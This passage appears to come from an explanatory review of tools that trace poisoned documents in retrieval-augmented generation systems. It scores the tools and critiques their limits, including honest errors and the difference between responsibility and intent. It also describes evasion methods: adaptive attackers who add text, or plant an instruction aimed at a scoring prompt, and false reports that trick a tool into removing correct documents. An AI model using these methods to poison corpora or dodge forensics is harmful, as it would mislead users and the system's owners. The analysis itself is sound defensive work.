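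Cui and Liu use the term "false positive rate" differently. Suppose a document of 1,000 characters contains a planted passage of 40 characters, and the tool names 50 characters, 30 of which are planted. These are the scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30 / 50 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 30 / 40 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) | 0.67 |
| Overlap (intersection over union) | 30 / (50 + 40 − 30) | 0.50 |
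| Their false positive rate | 20 / 50 | 40% |
| Usual false positive rate | 20 / 960 | 2% |

Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter on five attacks and six generators. Averaged over the generators, its F1 was 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, with false positive rates of at most 13% and 23%. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin scored far lower, but they name whole documents, so they could hardly score well on this measure. When Cui and Liu extended them to pick out a short passage, their F1 was 0.28 to 0.82 on the four open-weight generators, compared with 0.77 to 0.98 for RAGCharacter.

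These figures are weaker evidence about cause than they seem. RAGCharacter produces two passages. The first is the smallest one it found whose masking affects the error, and the second is for the investigator's report. The scores use the second, which is the wording of the wrong answer whenever the document contains it. Its average overlap with the marked passages on Natural Questions was 84% to 97%, which suggests that the marked passages were usually little longer than the wrong answer. A plain text search for the wrong answer might do nearly as well, but it was not among the seven baselines. Cui and Liu acknowledge that their method may favour attacks that state the wrong answer explicitly.

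The scores also cover only answers that matched a planted wrong answer. GPT-5-mini gave such answers to 3% to 10% of the questions and declined to answer 88% to 97%. These tests don't measure whether RAGCharacter could trace a refusal attack.

### Attackers who know the method

The RAGForensics and RAGOrigin papers also tested their tools against attackers who knew how the tools worked. Against RAGForensics, the attacker added to each planted document either a misleading statement about its purpose or the correct answer alongside the false one. The tool's accuracy stayed at 96.4% or higher, and it missed at most 4.7% of the planted documents.

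Attackers tried to evade RAGOrigin by adding benign text, text aimed at another question, or text chosen to lower two of its three scores. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin had a false positive rate of at most 4% and missed almost no planted documents. Results were similar when several planted documents worked only in combination, when rival attackers wanted different answers to the same question, and when the attacker had deleted every correct document about the question.

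One of these tests helps explain why the tool held up. Zhang and colleagues planted an instruction targeting the prompt used for the influence score. That score fell, but similarity and relevance stayed high enough to expose the documents. An attacker can't easily lower the similarity score, because a document has to rank highly to reach the generator at all. High similarity can also count against honest documents, since a company's FAQ page can match a question just as closely as a planted document.

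These results are strong, but they come from the people who designed the tools and thought of the attacks. Cui and Liu ran both tools as baselines, but scored them by character, so their results don't confirm the document-level rates. They leave attackers who adapt to RAGCharacter for future work.

### False reports and honest errors

All three tools rely on the user's report being honest. If an attacker reports the correct answer, 1932, as wrong, RAGForensics will search for documents that induce that answer and find A, B and C. Its judge is instructed to ignore whether the answer is true, so the tool would remove the three correct documents and leave the two false ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGOrigin has the same weakness and recommend that a person check the report before anyone deletes anything.

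The experiments also start from successful attacks, so there is always a planted document to find. Real reports of wrong answers will include some caused by misprints, outdated pages and generator errors. The table shows predictions, not test results, for the bridge example, based on the rules of the two document-level tools.

| Why the system answered 1923 | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|
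| An attacker planted D and E | Accuses D and E | Accuses D and E |
| D and E copied an old misprint | Accuses D and E | Probably accuses D and E |
| The generator learned 1923 in training, and no document gives it | Accuses nothing and reports no attack | Reports no attack |
| The generator misread A, and no document gives 1923 | Probably accuses nothing and reports no attack | Accuses whichever candidates score highest |

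The last two rows depend on how each tool checks whether a wrong answer arose without an attack. RAGForensics removes the documents it has flagged and runs the question again. If the answer stays the same, it reports no attack. RAGOrigin runs the question through the generator without any documents and reports no attack if the wrong answer still appears.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin's check on 100 wrong answers per dataset from systems that nobody had attacked, and it correctly recognised 97% of them as ordinary errors. This is the most relevant test of such errors in these papers, but it mainly covers errors that the generator also makes without documents. Only those pass the check, so they must make up at least 97% of the sample. A wrong answer that came from a misprint or an outdated page would usually fail the check, and RAGOrigin would go on to search for planted documents.

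Even a 97% success rate may not be enough if attacks are rare. Suppose an owner receives 1,000 reports, 10 about attacks and 990 about errors like those in the test. The check would wrongly pass about 30 of the 990 to the tracing stage, along with at most 10 real attacks. At least three out of four tracing runs would then start from an error that no attack caused, and in each of these the clustering step would label at least one document as planted.

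The check can also dismiss a real attack. If the generator would answer 1923 even without documents, the tool will stop there, although the attacker planted D and E. This problem is more serious for refusal attacks on private records. A generator that wasn't trained on a company's files will normally answer "I don't know" without documents, which looks the same as the refusal the attacker wanted.

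RAGForensics and RAGOrigin limit their claims to attacks meant to produce a chosen answer or a refusal, and exclude attacks meant to produce any wrong answer.

### Responsibility and intent

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin label documents "poisoned" or "benign", but they measure something closer to a document's responsibility for an answer. In the experiments, the poisoned documents are also the responsible ones, because the researchers planted them and know which they are. In a real corpus, a page written in good faith can be fully responsible for a wrong answer because it contains a misprint or outdated facts.

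As Cui and Liu point out, a document can also support a wrong answer without having caused it. RAGForensics uses a judge model to assess each document separately, so it can flag one that the generator didn't use. Removing the document and running the query again gives evidence about whether it caused the answer, but this test can't distinguish a deliberate falsehood from an accidental error.

Evidence of intent has to come from other sources. An investigator could look at who added the document and when, whether the same account added others like it, and whether the text matches one question unusually closely. RAGOrigin's relevance scores can help with the last check, but a legitimate FAQ page would also score highly. None of the three tools uses a document's history or information about its author.

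How much this matters depends on what the owner plans to do. Removing D and E from the search index requires only good evidence that they caused the error, and the owner can restore them later. Blocking the person who added them, or telling customers that the company was attacked, requires evidence that the person meant to deceive.

All three tools would also miss a malicious document that has not caused a wrong answer. They start from a user's report, and users have no wrong answer to report if the retriever never fetches the attacker's false page. A small change to the retriever could still bring that page into the prompt later.
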